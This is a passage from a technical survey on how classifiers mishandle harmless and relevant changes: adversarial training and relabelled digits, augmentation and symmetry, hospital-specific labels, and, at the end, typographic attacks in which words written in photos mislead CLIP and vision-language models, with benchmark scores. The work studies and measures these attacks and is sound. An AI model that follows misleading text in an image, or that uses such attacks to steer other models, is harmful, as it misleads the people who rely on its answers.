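The proof is still valid, but it only guarantees that the answer won't change. That answer can still be wrong if the right label changes, which can happen within a bound of 0.4 for many images.

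### Features that survive too much

Such a network can reach 99% accuracy on ordinary digits. This is surprising because we would expect a network that ignores something that defines a digit to make mistakes on the normal test set too.

Part of the explanation is that MNIST is unusually tidy. Its digits are centred and straightened, and its pixels are mostly black or white. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large dataset collected this way might not contain their altered digits. The network therefore never trains on examples where the old label conflicts with the right one. The other part is that a tidy dataset can contain features that predict the label well and are very hard to change, but don't define the class. For example, the number of bright pixels should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and ℓ∞ noise of 0.4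 doesn't remove this correlation.

They call these overly-robust features and describe them with a small model. Each input has a true class z, which is +1 or −1, and these two features:

- x₁ = z/2, so it is always +0.5 or −0.5. The oracle's label is the sign of x₁.
- x₂ is +1 or −1. It matches z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, where k describes how varied the data are.

With k = 100, which stands for all the inputs people could label, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, so it is nearly useless. Collecting and cleaning a dataset removes unusual cases and lowers k. With k = 1.02, x₂ matches the class 99% of the time.

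Now let an attacker change each feature by up to 0.99. Changing x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49 flips the true label. Changing x₂ from 1 to 0.01 leaves its sign as it was. Ignoring a few mislabelled examples, this gives the following scores for two simple classifiers:

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered data | Worst-case accuracy, old labels | Worst-case agreement with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ | 100% | 0% | 100% |
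| Sign of x₂ | 99% | 99% | 0% |

Adversarial training optimises the middle score, so with this bound it selects the classifier that is always wrong in the worst case over the one that is always right.

The model also includes many features that are each only slightly related to the class. An ordinary classifier adds them up to gain a little accuracy, and an attacker can then change its answer by shifting each one a tiny amount. In this model, sensitivity errors and invariance errors therefore both come from features that predict the label in the dataset but don't determine it.

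As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues suggest data augmentation, which means training on copies of the data with random harmless changes. Randomising x₂ would make it useless and leave x₁ as the only good predictor. On MNIST, they trained networks against an attacker who first rotated and shifted each digit slightly and then added noise within the bound. This made high robustness at large bounds harder to reach, which is a good sign because a high score at those bounds requires wrong answers. The augmented networks also agreed with people on the relabelled digits more often than networks trained without augmentation. However, the augmented networks trained with large bounds still did worse than an undefended network.

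### Damage from small bounds

The logical argument applies only where ε reaches ε*(x). With a bound of 0.4 in the model above, no attacker can flip x₁, so the correct classifier gets a perfect score and training does not favor a different one. If we could choose a safe bound for every image, this part of the argument would not apply, although the model might still be too sensitive to larger harmless changes.

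Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained with bounds below 0.1 made more invariance errors than an undefended one. The relabelled digits differ from the originals by up to 0.3 or 0.4, so that training did not require the networks to ignore such changes. They did so anyway, which neither the lemma nor the model with two features predicts.

One plausible explanation is that training against small changes flattens a network's response to all changes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how steeply a network's outputs change near a test image. For a small MNIST network, adversarial training with a bound of 0.1 cut this steepness from 67 to 9. If outputs change more slowly in every direction, a relevant change has to be larger before the answer switches. In signal detection terms, this would raise the threshold without improving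 discrimination. However, nobody has tested this explanation on the relabelled digits, and the finding comes from one dataset and a few dozen images.

Sometimes the same defect causes both errors, as with the planted pixel in shiftMNIST, and then there is no tradeoff. In 2019 Jacobsen and colleagues revisited the two-spheres problem with a classifier that ignored 10 of 500 coordinates. They could again move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer, but this classifier also made sensitivity errors. If you shrink the coordinates it uses and increase the ignored ones to compensate, a point on the outer sphere stays there but the answer becomes "inner". A classifier that used all 500 coordinates would make neither error.

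Real networks may have a similar problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) links their poor robustness to the high dimension of the set of images they accept for a class. A network that accepts far too many images as cats is too invariant. Some of those images will also be close to photographs of dogs, so a small change to a dog photograph can easily make the network classify it as a cat. Shrinking the set could reduce both errors.

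Even so, each error needs its own test. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) compares classifiers of networks of linked items with a reference classifier whose answers are treated as correct. It calls a classifier "over-robust" where it keeps its answer even though the reference classifier's answer changes. Two classifiers with the same adversarial robustness can differ in over-robustness.

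### Whether real classes are far enough apart

Yang and colleagues reject the idea that robustness must come at the cost of accuracy. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes and found it to be several times the usual perturbation bound:

| Dataset | Usual bound in their tests | Closest pair from different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
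| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy images, and Restricted ImageNet also has a handful of such exceptions.

From this separation they prove that a classifier can be both robust and perfectly accurate on the data. Let 2r be the smallest distance between classes, and suppose the classifier gives every image the label of the closest class. An 8 from the dataset is at distance 0 from the 8s and at least 2r from the other digits, so it is labeled correctly. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from the 8s and more than r from the other digits, so its label stays the same.

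For MNIST, r is about 0.37, so the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered by up to 0.3 fall within that radius, and this ideal classifier must give each one its original label. It would score 100% for both accuracy and robustness and still disagree with people about every altered digit that they now label differently. The distance between images in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to the distance to the nearest image that people would label differently. Yang and colleagues say that their measurements concern the images in the datasets, and that pictures of dogs that look like cats may exist elsewhere.

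Their result is about another tradeoff, between robustness and accuracy on clean images, and is more convincing there. They blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy and show that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, recovers some of it. With one robust training method on SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. But proving that a robust classifier exists doesn't show that a network can learn it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns against this inference and argues that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification.

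### Photographs

MNIST is a weak basis for general claims because its digits are nearly black and white, and a change of 0.4 would be very large for a photograph. Tramèr and colleagues expected the problem to appear in other images only once networks became robust enough.

That now seems to have happened for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that classified 73.7% of the 10,000 test images correctly under attacks of up to 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then examined the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the network and judged that 727 no longer fitted their original labels. An image counted as still fitting if at least two of the four judges named the original class, or if one person did with high confidence.

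In 39% of the 727 images, or roughly 280, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer because the attack had produced a clear picture of another class. The rest showed no clear object, so the oracle's answer would be "none of these". The changes in the first group were relevant, although researchers had long treated the bound as safe. The benchmark recorded each of the network's answers to these images as a failure, and the network would have to make invariance errors to score better on them.

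An attack within the bound turned some images into another class, even though the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is about seven times as far apart as the bound.

The study probably misses other cases, because Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would give the original label to all 7,371 images the network got right, and any invariance errors would be among those images. There were also few judges, and all the human judges worked on the project. Still, the size of the effect fits another result in the paper. The team extrapolated from networks of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, close to their estimate of 90.5% for people on the attacked images.

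The problem may well get worse as defences improve. Attacks on ordinary networks usually look like faint noise, while attacks on robust networks tend to add visible features of another class. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to attack robust networks fooled people more easily. If so, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct will more often be wrong as networks become more robust.

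More recent evidence on photographs is limited. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a lecture audience agreed with a network's new answers for images altered by 8/255, but there were only two images and the audience chose from a short list of classes. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people were asked to spot altered images, and 8/255 was the example of a strong alteration. This suggests that changes at the usual bound are more visible than researchers often assume, though a visible change can still be harmless.

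*Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (Yeats, Darwin and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of invariance errors beyond MNIST. It used diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to make small edits that move an image into another class. Robust networks did very poorly on the edited images and became increasingly invariant to the edits. They were also less accurate and less confident on clean training images that were close to their edited versions. This would help explain why robust training lowers ordinary accuracy, since a network near a class border can't both keep its output steady and respond to a real change of class.

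A related worry is that robust networks could miss signs of disease in medical images, where small details may matter more. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) found that networks using only features that a change of 4/255 can disrupt still classified biomedical images well above chance. Robust networks, which rely less on such features, lost accuracy, and lost more at 8/255. This doesn't prove that they miss signs of disease, because, as with the bright pixels in MNIST, a feature that predicts a label doesn't necessarily determine it.

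There is also little evidence about large changes to photographs. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), it is an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to large changes that leave a model's answer the same.

### Training on the new labels

If training on outdated labels causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to correct them. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried this on MNIST. They generated altered digits with the automated method of Tramèr and colleagues, asked ten people to label 500 of them, and added the labeled digits to the training data. They tested the networks on the handmade digits from the earlier study and on 100 digits altered by an ordinary attack with a bound of 0.3.

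| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under ordinary attack | Agreement with people on relabelled digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then relabelled digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at the same time | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adding the relabelled digits afterwards undid much of the robustness, while training on both at once gave a better balance. Human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues instead used the labels that came with the automated method, further training cut the ordinary network's clean accuracy to 7.9%.

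The balance improved, but it's less clear that discrimination did. If we treat agreement on relabelled digits as hits and failures under attack as false alarms, adversarial training alone has a d-prime of about 1.42 and simultaneous training about 1.36. The comparison is rough because an attacker chose the harmless changes to be as damaging as possible, but on these numbers simultaneous training mostly moved the threshold. Training was unstable, and at one point the network reached 87% and 76%, for a d-prime of about 1.83. That would be a real improvement, but the researchers chose this point after seeing the results. The method might also do better with more than the 500 relabelled digits used in training.

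Asking people to label new images throughout training would be expensive, so Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) used automatic estimates instead in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. They wanted networks to resist changes of up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, a range in which some altered images keep their label and others start to look like something else. For example, a frog may begin to resemble a deer, but standard training still treats "frog" as the correct label. Raising the bound from 8/255 to 16/255 in the standard method cut accuracy on unaltered images from 81% to 65%.

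The method trains as usual until the perturbation limit reaches 12/255, then alternates between two kinds of step. In the first, the attacked image must stay close to the original by a learned measure of visual similarity, and the network must keep its answer. In the second, the attack may make the image look like another class. The network is then trained to match a mixture of its own predictions for the original image and for a strongly altered version, so it may partly change its answer.

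With a large network, this method matched the clean accuracy of the best earlier method, about 85%. Accuracy under attack rose from 56.2% to 58.0% at 8/255 and from 30.9% to 35.3% at 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues also noticed that high-contrast images kept their apparent class under larger changes than low-contrast images did. The gains were larger for high-contrast images, where robustness at large bounds is more likely to be appropriate.

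These results show better resistance to changes that are probably harmless. They can't show whether the network responds any better to relevant changes, because every score used the original labels and none came from images that people had relabelled. The method also uses the network's own predictions to decide when an image has changed class, so a network that already misses a relevant change may keep missing it.

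## Invariances declared in advance through data augmentation and symmetry

A developer can name particular changes that the model should ignore, such as half-turns, crops or shifts in colour, instead of looking for a safe distance. Tramèr and colleagues found that this partly repaired their robust digit networks. Data augmentation applies such a transformation T to a training image x and keeps the original label, which assumes that the oracle's answer stays the same, o(T(x)) = o(x). This assumption is easier to check than one about every change within a distance, because anyone can look at a few rotated or cropped images, but it can hold for some images and fail for others.

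### Symmetries that fit only part of the data

Developers can also build the assumption into the network's architecture. An invariant network gives the same output when its input is transformed, regardless of what it has learned. An equivariant network's output changes to match the transformation, so mirroring the scene in front of a robot also mirrors the robot's movement.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, describe how such a symmetry can relate to the task. Take an input x from the data and a transformation g. At that input, the symmetry is:

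- correct, if gx also occurs in the data and has the answer that the symmetry requires;
- incorrect, if gx occurs in the data but has a different answer;
- extrinsic, if gx never occurs in the data.

All three can apply to the same network. A half-turn leaves a 0 as a 0, turns a 6 into a 9, and turns a 4 into a shape that doesn't appear in the dataset.

Incorrect symmetry puts a ceiling on accuracy. Call all the inputs that the transformations turn into one another an orbit. An invariant network has to give the whole orbit one answer, so the best it can do is choose the most common label. It then gets every other input in the orbit wrong:

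k(orbit) = min over labels y of Σ p(z), summed over the z in the orbit with o(z) ≠ y

Here p(z) is how often the input z occurs. Summing k over all orbits gives the lowest error rate any invariant network can reach, regardless of its size or how much data it is trained on.

Suppose that 6s and 9s each make up 10% of the data, and that a half-turn changes every 6 into an equally common 9. Each orbit is half 6s and half 9s, so the network must misclassify at least half of the inputs in these orbits, or 10% of all the data. If every orbit instead had three 6s for each 9, the minimum error would be 5%, but the network could only reach it by labeling every 9 as a 6. The overall error can therefore be low even when the network gets every example of one class wrong.

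If the network reads a 6 correctly, it makes an invariance error when someone turns the 6 into a 9, and changing the threshold cannot prevent this.

Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that was invariant to quarter-turns and mirror images:

| Accuracy | Ordinary network | Invariant network |
|---|---|---|
| All printed digits | 96.6% | 92.5% |
| Printed 6 | 94.9% | 63.1% |
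| Printed 9 | 96.1% | 76.2% |
| All handwritten digits | 98.2% | 96.2% |
| Handwritten 6 | 98.0% | 93.7% |
| Handwritten 2 | 98.6% | 91.8% |

The invariant network did slightly better on printed digits than the predicted ceiling of 90%, probably because a rotated 9 doesn't exactly match a 6 in some fonts. Handwriting gives more clues, so accuracy on handwritten 6s fell much less. Accuracy fell more on handwritten 2s because a mirrored 2 can look like a 5, a problem that a developer who had thought only about 6 and 9 would have missed.

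Augmentation can cause the same problem in an ordinary network. If training turns half of the images upside down, then half of the images that look like a 6 are upside-down 9s labeled "9", and the network cannot determine which label is correct.

A mismatched symmetry can also make a model's confidence unreliable. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) extends the error bound to calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The paper also finds that a mismatch can make a model's limitations look like ambiguity in the data. For example, a reader can tell a printed 6 from a 9, but a network that can't distinguish them can at best give each a probability of 50%.

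### Transformed inputs that never occur

Extrinsic symmetry doesn't force any errors, since the network only has to treat real inputs like inputs it will never see, and it can even help. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*. Their network saw two images of three coloured ducks, with the ducks rotated by a multiple of 45 degrees in the second, and had to identify the rotation. If the camera looks straight down, rotating both images together doesn't change the answer. With a tilted camera, a rotated image no longer looks like any real view, so the symmetry is extrinsic. The symmetric network still did better than an ordinary one, especially with little training data. Training the ordinary network on rotated copies helped almost as much.

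In another version, the researchers reversed the direction of the correct rotation whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Rotating the scene could then change the answer, so the assumed symmetry was incorrect. Reversing a rotation of 0 or 180 degrees has no effect, so those labels stayed the same. For the other six of the eight rotations, half of each orbit has the opposite label. The invariant network's maximum accuracy is therefore 2/8 × 100% + 6/8 × 50% = 62.5%, which matched the measured accuracy. Training on rotated copies now made the ordinary network worse too.

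However, extrinsic symmetry can hurt performance. In the 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues had a robot push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two halves of the workspace were different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never occurred in the data. An ordinary network succeeded 99.5% of the time and a mirror-symmetric one 71.5%. The ordinary network could distinguish left from right directly, but the symmetric one had to learn which shade was on which side.

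Even an augmentation that never changes the right answer can reduce accuracy. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) studied ModelNet40, a set of 3D computer models of objects in 40 categories. A rotated chair is still a chair, but the objects in this dataset are nearly all upright. Training on randomly rotated copies cut accuracy on the ordinary test objects from 78% to 62%.

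The likely reason is that orientation was useful evidence. A classifier given only an estimate of each object's orientation named the right category 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. Training on rotated copies makes that evidence unusable. But the network classified only 17% of rotated test objects correctly without those copies, compared with 62% when trained on them. So the augmentation removed many sensitivity errors but lowered accuracy on upright objects by 16 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the model will be given rotated objects.

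To find out whether a dataset has preferred orientations, Lawrence and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the original inputs from randomly rotated ones. An accuracy of 50% means there are none. The classifier reached 94% on ModelNet40 and 98% on QM9, a collection of small molecules. Yet training on rotated copies helped or did no significant harm for nearly all the QM9 properties they tried to predict. QM9's orientations probably come from the software that generated the structures, and they reveal little about the properties. So before using an augmentation, it's worth checking both whether it preserves the label and whether the information it removes helps predict the answer.

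Lawrence and colleagues disagree with Wang and colleagues about 6 and 9. They treat the two as different digits that merely look alike, so they consider a rotated 6 still a 6 and the symmetry correct. They point out that networks can distinguish the two quite accurately. The disagreement is about the oracle. If people read the rotated image as a 9, the rotation was a relevant change.

### Classes that lose while the average improves

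Cropping can't be undone, so it isn't a symmetry in the sense above, but it can go wrong in a similar way. The standard augmentation for ImageNet cuts a random rectangle from each training image and enlarges it. By default, the rectangle can cover as little as 8% of the picture. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel, and ImageNet has a separate class for wheels.

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks with different minimum crop sizes. Smaller crops raised average accuracy, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown". A statistical test indicated that cropping failed to improve accuracy for 4.5% of classes with ResNet-50, 1.0% with a vision transformer and 0.1% with a newer convolutional network, so the problem's size depends a lot on the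 architecture.

They also tested six existing networks on cropped images. Some classes were still recognisable with 8% of the image left, while others became harder to recognise at around 50%. So the same crop can preserve the label for one class but not for another. This evidence is indirect because the tests used networks rather than people.

Balestriero and colleagues prove that if an augmentation changes the right answer for some images, and the network fits all the training labels, then the network must be wrong about some augmented images. This result is almost true by definition and doesn't explain why accuracy falls on ordinary test images. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) explains why. A heavily cropped car can look like a typical picture of a wheel, so the network learns to answer "car" when it sees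 a wheel. This resembles incorrect symmetry, where the transformed input is a realistic input with a different answer.

Wrong labels probably aren't the whole explanation, though. Balestriero and colleagues saw similar drops in accuracy on some classes from weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small and doesn't alter the images.

Much of the apparent damage comes from ImageNet's labels, which allow only one answer per image. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer labels that accept every plausible answer. For the 50 classes that cropping had harmed most, the average loss shrank from 5 points to 1. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. "Barn spider", previously an example of harm, had its highest accuracy with the strongest cropping. The remaining losses may still be slightly overestimated, because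 the researchers measured each one from the class's best score at any crop setting, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. With 50 test images per class, a loss of 4 points is only two images.

They then looked at which classes the network confused, leaving out animals because their labels are less reliable. About 53% of the confusions were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% were between things that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard, and 16% were between near-synonyms, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". With near-synonyms, stronger cropping mainly makes the network predict one label more often and the other less, so one class gains while the other loses, much like moving a threshold between two classes that can't be told apart. The remaining 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a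 pillow. These are more worrying because the network confuses them only when cropping is strong.

Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that cropping harmed, but those classes still got worse. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to changing the wrong classes. To help "wheel", a developer should crop "car" less, because the car crops cause the confusion. Kirichenko's team therefore looked for classes that the network wrongly predicted more often as cropping increased. For each one, they chose the crop size that gave the fewest total errors, counting both missed examples and false positives.

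| Cropping during training | All 1,000 classes | 50 most harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down to 8% of the image, all classes | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Down to 60%, all classes | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Adjusted for 50 classes that cause confusion | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The adjusted method recovered 2.4 of the 5.2 points that the harmed classes lose when the minimum crop drops from 60% to 8%, and it barely changed the average. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers seem to have chosen the classes and crop sizes using the same images as for the final scores. Removing crops from the harmed classes was much worse than doing nothing. Presumably the misleading car crops were still in the training data, but the wheel close-ups that might have offset them were gone.

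### One representation for unknown later tasks

Many vision encoders are trained once and then reused for tasks that their developers didn't have in mind. Balestriero and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, froze them, and trained only a new final layer to recognise species from iNaturalist, a collection with 10,000 classes. Adding random crops to the ImageNet training cut accuracy on one of these classes from 70% to 30%.

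The choice of augmentations matters even more in self-supervised learning, which trains an encoder without labels. A common method makes two altered copies of each image and trains the encoder to represent them alike. If the alterations include colour shifts, the developer is assuming that no later task will need colour. That assumption failed for the flower and food tasks described earlier.

Accuracy on a first task won't show whether an encoder has this problem. Sevetlidis (2026) argues this in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*. If you add the image's colour to any classifier's internal representation and have the final layer ignore it, the answers stay the same, but the representation now contains colour. So researchers who claim that a representation is invariant need evidence from how they trained or designed the network, or from measuring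 the representation directly.

One remedy is to keep the varying information but store it separately, so that each later task can use it or leave it out. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SplitJEPA*, propose a method that divides the representation into an invariant part and a varying part. The training data include pairs of observations that share whatever the developer wants to treat as invariant. For a robot that pushes a cube, a pair might show the same scene from two cameras. Training combines three aims:

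1. The representations of related observations, such as successive moments, should be close, so that each can help predict the other.
2. The invariant parts should agree within each matched pair.
3. The representation should keep varying across the data, so that the encoder can't satisfy the first two aims by giving every input the same output.

To see why this can work, suppose that the world has one shared factor, h, and one varying factor, v. Under the paper's assumptions, which include normally distributed factors, the first and third aims recover both factors but may leave them mixed by a rotation. The supposedly invariant part is then

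r = h cos θ + v sin θ

Within a matched pair, h is the same and v differs by Δv, so r differs by Δv sin θ. If r must be the same for both members and Δv isn't zero, sin θ must be zero, and r depends only on h. If v never changed within any pair, every angle would satisfy this requirement. With several varying factors, the pairs must together cover every direction of change. If the lighting always changed in fixed proportion to the camera angle, some combination of the two would stay constant, and the encoder could treat it as invariant content.

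The method worked almost perfectly on simulated data that met its assumptions. In simulated robot tasks, it helped most when the camera moved. With a changed camera, robots pushed a cube to within 10 cm of its target in 71.5% of trials using only the invariant part and 75.3% using both parts. The success rate was 25.0% with a similar encoder that lacked the split and 48.0% with R3M, an existing encoder for robots. Both versions did much worse at picking up a cube, succeeding in about 30% of trials or fewer. These tests require some sensitivity, because a robot that ignored the cube's position would fail.

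The guarantee holds only for the pairs that the developer chose. Hua and colleagues note that a change of camera matters for working out the viewpoint but not for recognising an object. Even with the split, the developer must decide in advance which changes are harmless, but a wrong decision does less damage because the varying part is still available. The robot experiments didn't test this advantage, because neither task required the robot to know where the camera was.

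### When the source of the data affects the answer

Other methods use the source of the data, such as a hospital or laboratory, to determine what a model should ignore. Researchers call each source an environment. If a model for diagnosing pneumonia is trained on X-rays from several hospitals, the goal is to find a representation f(x) such that the hospital e provides no further information about the diagnosis y once f(x) is known.

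This makes sense if the hospitals differ only in their scanners. In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, Slavutsky and Blei (2026) consider hospitals that also use different diagnostic criteria. The same X-ray can then have different correct labels in different hospitals, so a change of hospital sometimes matters. In general, no representation of the X-ray can make the hospital irrelevant to the label in this case.

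Trying to do so anyway can discard useful information. In the notation used earlier for mutual information, the amount that f discards is

I(y; x | f(x)) = I(y; e | f(x)) + I(y; x | e, f(x)) − I(y; e | x)

The first term on the right is the predictive information the hospital would add to f(x), and invariance methods try to reduce it. The second is what the full X-ray would add if we already knew f(x) and the hospital. The third is the same for every representation. If reducing the first term raises the second by a larger amount, the representation has lost predictive information overall.

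Suppose that pneumonia is equally common in every hospital. A representation that is blank for every X-ray then makes the first term zero, so it counts as perfectly invariant, but it contains no information about the diagnosis. Practical methods avoid this extreme by also penalising wrong predictions.

Slavutsky and Blei model the differences between hospitals instead of trying to remove them. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, their model can calculate the log-odds of pneumonia as

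β · f(x) + γₑ

All hospitals share the first part. The second part is a single number for each hospital, drawn from a normal distribution whose spread the model learns. In signal detection terms, each hospital has its own threshold for the diagnosis, while the evidence in the X-ray means the same thing everywhere. For a new hospital, the model averages over the thresholds that hospital might have. This describes hospitals well only if they differ mainly in how readily they make the diagnosis. The model can't represent a sign that counts for pneumonia in one hospital and against it in another.

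The method was tested on two versions of a task with coloured digits. In one, colour had no effect of its own on the label. In the other, colour changed the label's probability by an amount that varied between environments. In both versions, the method came closer to the best possible accuracy than ordinary training and three invariance methods did. Some test environments reversed the effect of colour, which had always gone in the same direction during training. The theory doesn't explain the good results there, because it assumes that new environments resemble the training ones.

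The method also had the highest accuracy at detecting tumours in tissue images from new hospitals and at predicting whether molecules would be active in four laboratory tests. On two of those tests, its accuracy was 82.8% and 86.6% with no measurable variation between training runs, while the other methods varied by several points or more. The model may have done this by giving nearly every molecule the more common answer. Separate accuracies for active and inactive molecules would show whether it did.

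## Text in images as distraction and as evidence

A developer who knows a model's task can decide in advance that colour or orientation should not affect the answer. A vision-language model gets a new task with each question, so the same part of an image can be irrelevant to one question and essential to the next. Text in the image is the clearest example. If a sticky note beside a clock has the word "taxi" on it, the note should not affect the answer to "What object is this?", but it determines the answer to "What is written on the note?"

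*Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) uses a street scene to illustrate the two ways a model can mishandle text in images. When asked whether a car can proceed, a model that relies on all text follows a misleading word and answers that the car must stop. A model trained to ignore text gets this question right, but then gives the speed limit as 60 km/h when the sign shows 20.

### How CLIP learned to read

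Researchers first noticed the problem in CLIP. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) showed that a short word written on or near an object could change how CLIP classified it. For example, an apple labelled "iPod" could be classified as an iPod. Unlike adversarial noise, this "typographic attack" requires no calculation or access to the model, and it works on many models that can read.

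CLIP is trained to match images with their captions, which rewards reading the text in images even though reading is not a separate training task. If the caption of a street photograph includes the name of a shop, reading the shop's sign is an easy way to find the match. The training would penalise relying on this text only if many captions omitted or contradicted the writing in their images, which is probably rare.

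### The route from a written word to the answer

Most CLIP image encoders are vision transformers. They divide an image into patches and keep a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch, plus a class token for the whole image. CLIP compares the final class token with the captions. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens. To update a token, a head distributes its attention over the tokens and adds a mixture of their contents, weighted by that attention, to the token being updated.

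Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced how words reach the class token. They printed wrong class names on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and trained linear probes at every layer to recover either the object or the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. At the last layer, the probe identified the word more than 99% of the time in every model they tested.

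To find the heads responsible, they measured how much of each head's attention went to writing when it updated the class token:

score = attention to patches with writing ÷ attention to all patches

They calculated this on 10,000 photographs with words added along the bottom edge. In the smallest model, ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy began to rise quickly only after these heads.

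Attention to a word doesn't prove that a head causes the error, so Hufe and colleagues also changed the attention directly. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the class token itself, 30% to a patch with a word on it and 10% to another patch. Raising the class token's share to 80% cuts the other two to 15% and 5%. Written words affected the answer less when the researchers raised the class token's share in the selected heads, and more when they lowered it.

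The head with the highest score in ViT-B also seems to detect whether an image contains text. It attended more to the patches of images with added words. Some unaltered photographs also drew high attention, and many of these contained watermarks or copyright tags. Using the amount of attention to distinguish images with added words from those without gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.887. So the encoder detects that text is present, but it can't determine whether the text is relevant because it never receives the user's question.

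It is less clear whether written words act through their spelling or their meaning. *Textural or Textual* (Wang and Ma, 2025) compared synonyms, such as "sofa" and "couch", with paronyms, such as "desert" and "dessert", which look alike but differ in meaning. An encoder that works mainly from spelling should treat the paronyms as similar, while one that works from meaning should treat the synonyms as similar. The paper found that spelling and meaning compete in the early layers. Later layers separated meanings better, but mostly because they separated spellings better. Only the last block of layers clearly distinguished words by meaning.

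If that is right, most of the encoder's layers represent a written word more like a visual texture than a concept. The layers that contain many of the reading heads would then have little information about whether a word fits the scene.

### Sticky notes in real photographs

Most tests of typographic attacks add the words by computer. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes in which a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word lay next to an object. The set covers 660 objects and 206 words, including road terms such as "no left turn". They also made two edited copies of each photograph, one with the writing covered in the colour of the note and one with the same word put back in a computer typeface.

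They first tested 99 encoders of the CLIP type, which had to choose between the name of the object and the written word. Handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and typed ones by 36. The accuracy of ViT-L-14-336, one of OpenAI's original CLIP encoders, fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. Random guessing would give 50%, so this encoder chose the written word more often than the object's name. Larger notes lowered accuracy more, but the size of the encoder made no noticeable difference.

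The training data made a large difference. Among encoders of one design, those trained on a large pool of web images scored 88.7% on the handwritten words, compared with 71.2% when an existing CLIP model had first selected the pairs whose images and captions it rated most similar. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that this filtering passes the existing model's weakness on to the new encoders. A plausible reason is that a CLIP model that reads will rate any image highly if words from its caption are printed in it, so training on the filtered data rewards reading even more.

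We can't tell from these scores whether the more robust encoders use text selectively, because an encoder that couldn't read at all would also score very well. Differences in reading ability may partly explain the results. Encoders that divided the image into smaller patches were generally easier to mislead, perhaps because they could read small words that the other encoders couldn't.

The results for full vision-language models are more informative. These models saw each photograph and a question with two options, such as "clock" and "taxi":

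| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

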